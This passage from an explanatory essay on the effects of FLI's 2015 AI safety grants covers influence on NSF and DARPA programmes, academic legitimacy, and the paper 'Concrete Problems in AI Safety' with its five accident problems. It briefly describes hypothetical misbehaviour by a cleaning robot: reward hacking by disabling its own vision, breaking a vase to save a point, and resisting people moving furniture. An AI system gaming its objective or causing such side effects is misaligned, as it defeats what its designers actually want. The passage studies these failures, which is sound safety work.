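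Relabelling can still have some benefit. A specialist in software proofs who wins a safety grant for familiar work may go to a safety workshop, meet people with different problems and send a student to work on one of them. But a funder hoping for that could spend less by paying only for the workshop.

### Government calls and academic opinion

The grants may have had their largest effects on people who never received one. In Open Philanthropy's best example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) included language similar to FLI's, which Stuart Russell had argued for, in a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Such a call could easily matter more than FLI's whole competition, because the NSF has far more money to spend.

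The evidence links this call more closely to FLI's open letter than to its grants. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the foundation, had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, but it did not know whether the competition had also played a part. FLI might therefore have had the same influence by publishing the letter without awarding any grants. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell could influence government calls more than it had expected.

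The suggested link to DARPA is much weaker. Open Philanthropy thought the interest and press coverage around the round might have contributed to DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but it had no specific information to support this. DARPA could well have started the programme without FLI, because neural networks were becoming more useful but remained very hard to understand, and a military agency would want to know why a system had identified something as a target.

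Open Philanthropy also believed the round had made AI safety seem more legitimate and prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on it. Some of the winners' talks show signs of this. Thomas Dietterich's presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016 was about making AI robust, and he spoke on the subject again at a White House workshop that June. Russell lectured at CERN and spoke to the US National Intelligence Council.

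Dietterich and Russell were prominent before they won FLI grants, and probably lent more prestige to the programme than they gained from it. A peer-reviewed grant would have mattered more to a student or a new professor, who could use it to show a sceptical department that the subject was respectable. The 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning is better evidence of this effect, since it gave younger researchers somewhere to present their work. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field, although the lead organiser, Steinhardt, was an Open Philanthropy adviser.

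Open Philanthropy had the impression that journalists were also becoming more accurate and sympathetic about AI risk, but it was unsure how large the change was or how much the round had contributed.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Christiano, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had all taken part in the 2015 round, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three colleagues at Google and OpenAI. They wanted to avoid relying on superintelligence, which they thought could make discussion of safety needlessly speculative. They focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and described five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

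Like the 2015 priorities document, the paper used a cleaning robot as its example:

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest 2015 heading |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Validity |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | Validity |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it cannot ask about every object | Control |
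| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket | None |
| Distribution shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never seen one | Validity |

Amodei and colleagues grouped these by where the design went wrong. In the first two, the designer chose the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designer can judge the robot's behaviour correctly but lacks the resources to do so often. The last two can occur even with the right objective, because the robot is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

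The discussion of side effects shows how specific the paper was. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 1 for taking the long way round a vase. It will break the vase to save a point. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list.

A general penalty for changing anything would cover them all, but the robot would then also try to stop people from moving the furniture. The designer could instead penalize only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This works better, except when the robot is already carrying something heavy, because doing nothing might mean dropping it. A student could build a small simulation of any of these proposals in a few weeks, which was less true of much of the 2015 document.

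The paper drew heavily on research FLI had funded. At least seven of its references also appear on FLI's list of results from the round, including the main papers from Russell's and Evans's projects. The section on oversight is close to Christiano's grant proposal, and part of the section on unfamiliar conditions deals with the problem Steinhardt and Liang addressed the same month.

FLI probably did more to improve the paper than to bring it about. Christiano had already been writing informal posts about AI control, and posts like these partly inspired the paper. Amodei and Chris Olah were working at Google, which did not need FLI's money. Open Philanthropy tentatively suggested that the round might have increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety. If it did, his unpaid influence on the subject could outweigh most of the funded projects' influence, but there is no way to tell what he would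 have done otherwise.

### What became of the four headings

The Future of Life Institute's priorities document gave equal standing to verification, validity, security and control. Amodei and colleagues treated verification and security as peripheral. They praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system but noted that such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning. They listed security among related problems, alongside privacy, fairness, misuse, transparency and policy.

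Later writers often started from the five problems, as FLI partly did in 2018. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark and adopted its list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also used the list, but added a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covered monitoring and the wider effects of AI on society.

The divisions of 2025 and 2026 draw on both traditions. Two of the three largest groups in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review, unusual data and badly specified systems, closely resemble problems from the 2016 paper, and the third, poor monitoring, is related to that paper's oversight problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by contrast, kept the terms validation, verification and control. That is weak evidence of FLI's influence, since the first two terms came from software engineering.

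FLI's headings classify research by the kind of assurance people want about a system, so they can still apply when the technology changes. The five problems are particular ways a learning system can go wrong, so they are more useful to someone choosing an experiment but may need additions when systems change. For example, neither the headings nor the original five problems had a separate category for monitoring systems in use.

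Security is the clearest case of a subject that grew without much help from FLI, which gave it one small grant across its first two rounds. In 2017 Steinhardt and his co-authors described an "explosion" of research on the security of machine learning, which they attributed to the growing use of machine learning in tasks such as detecting malware.
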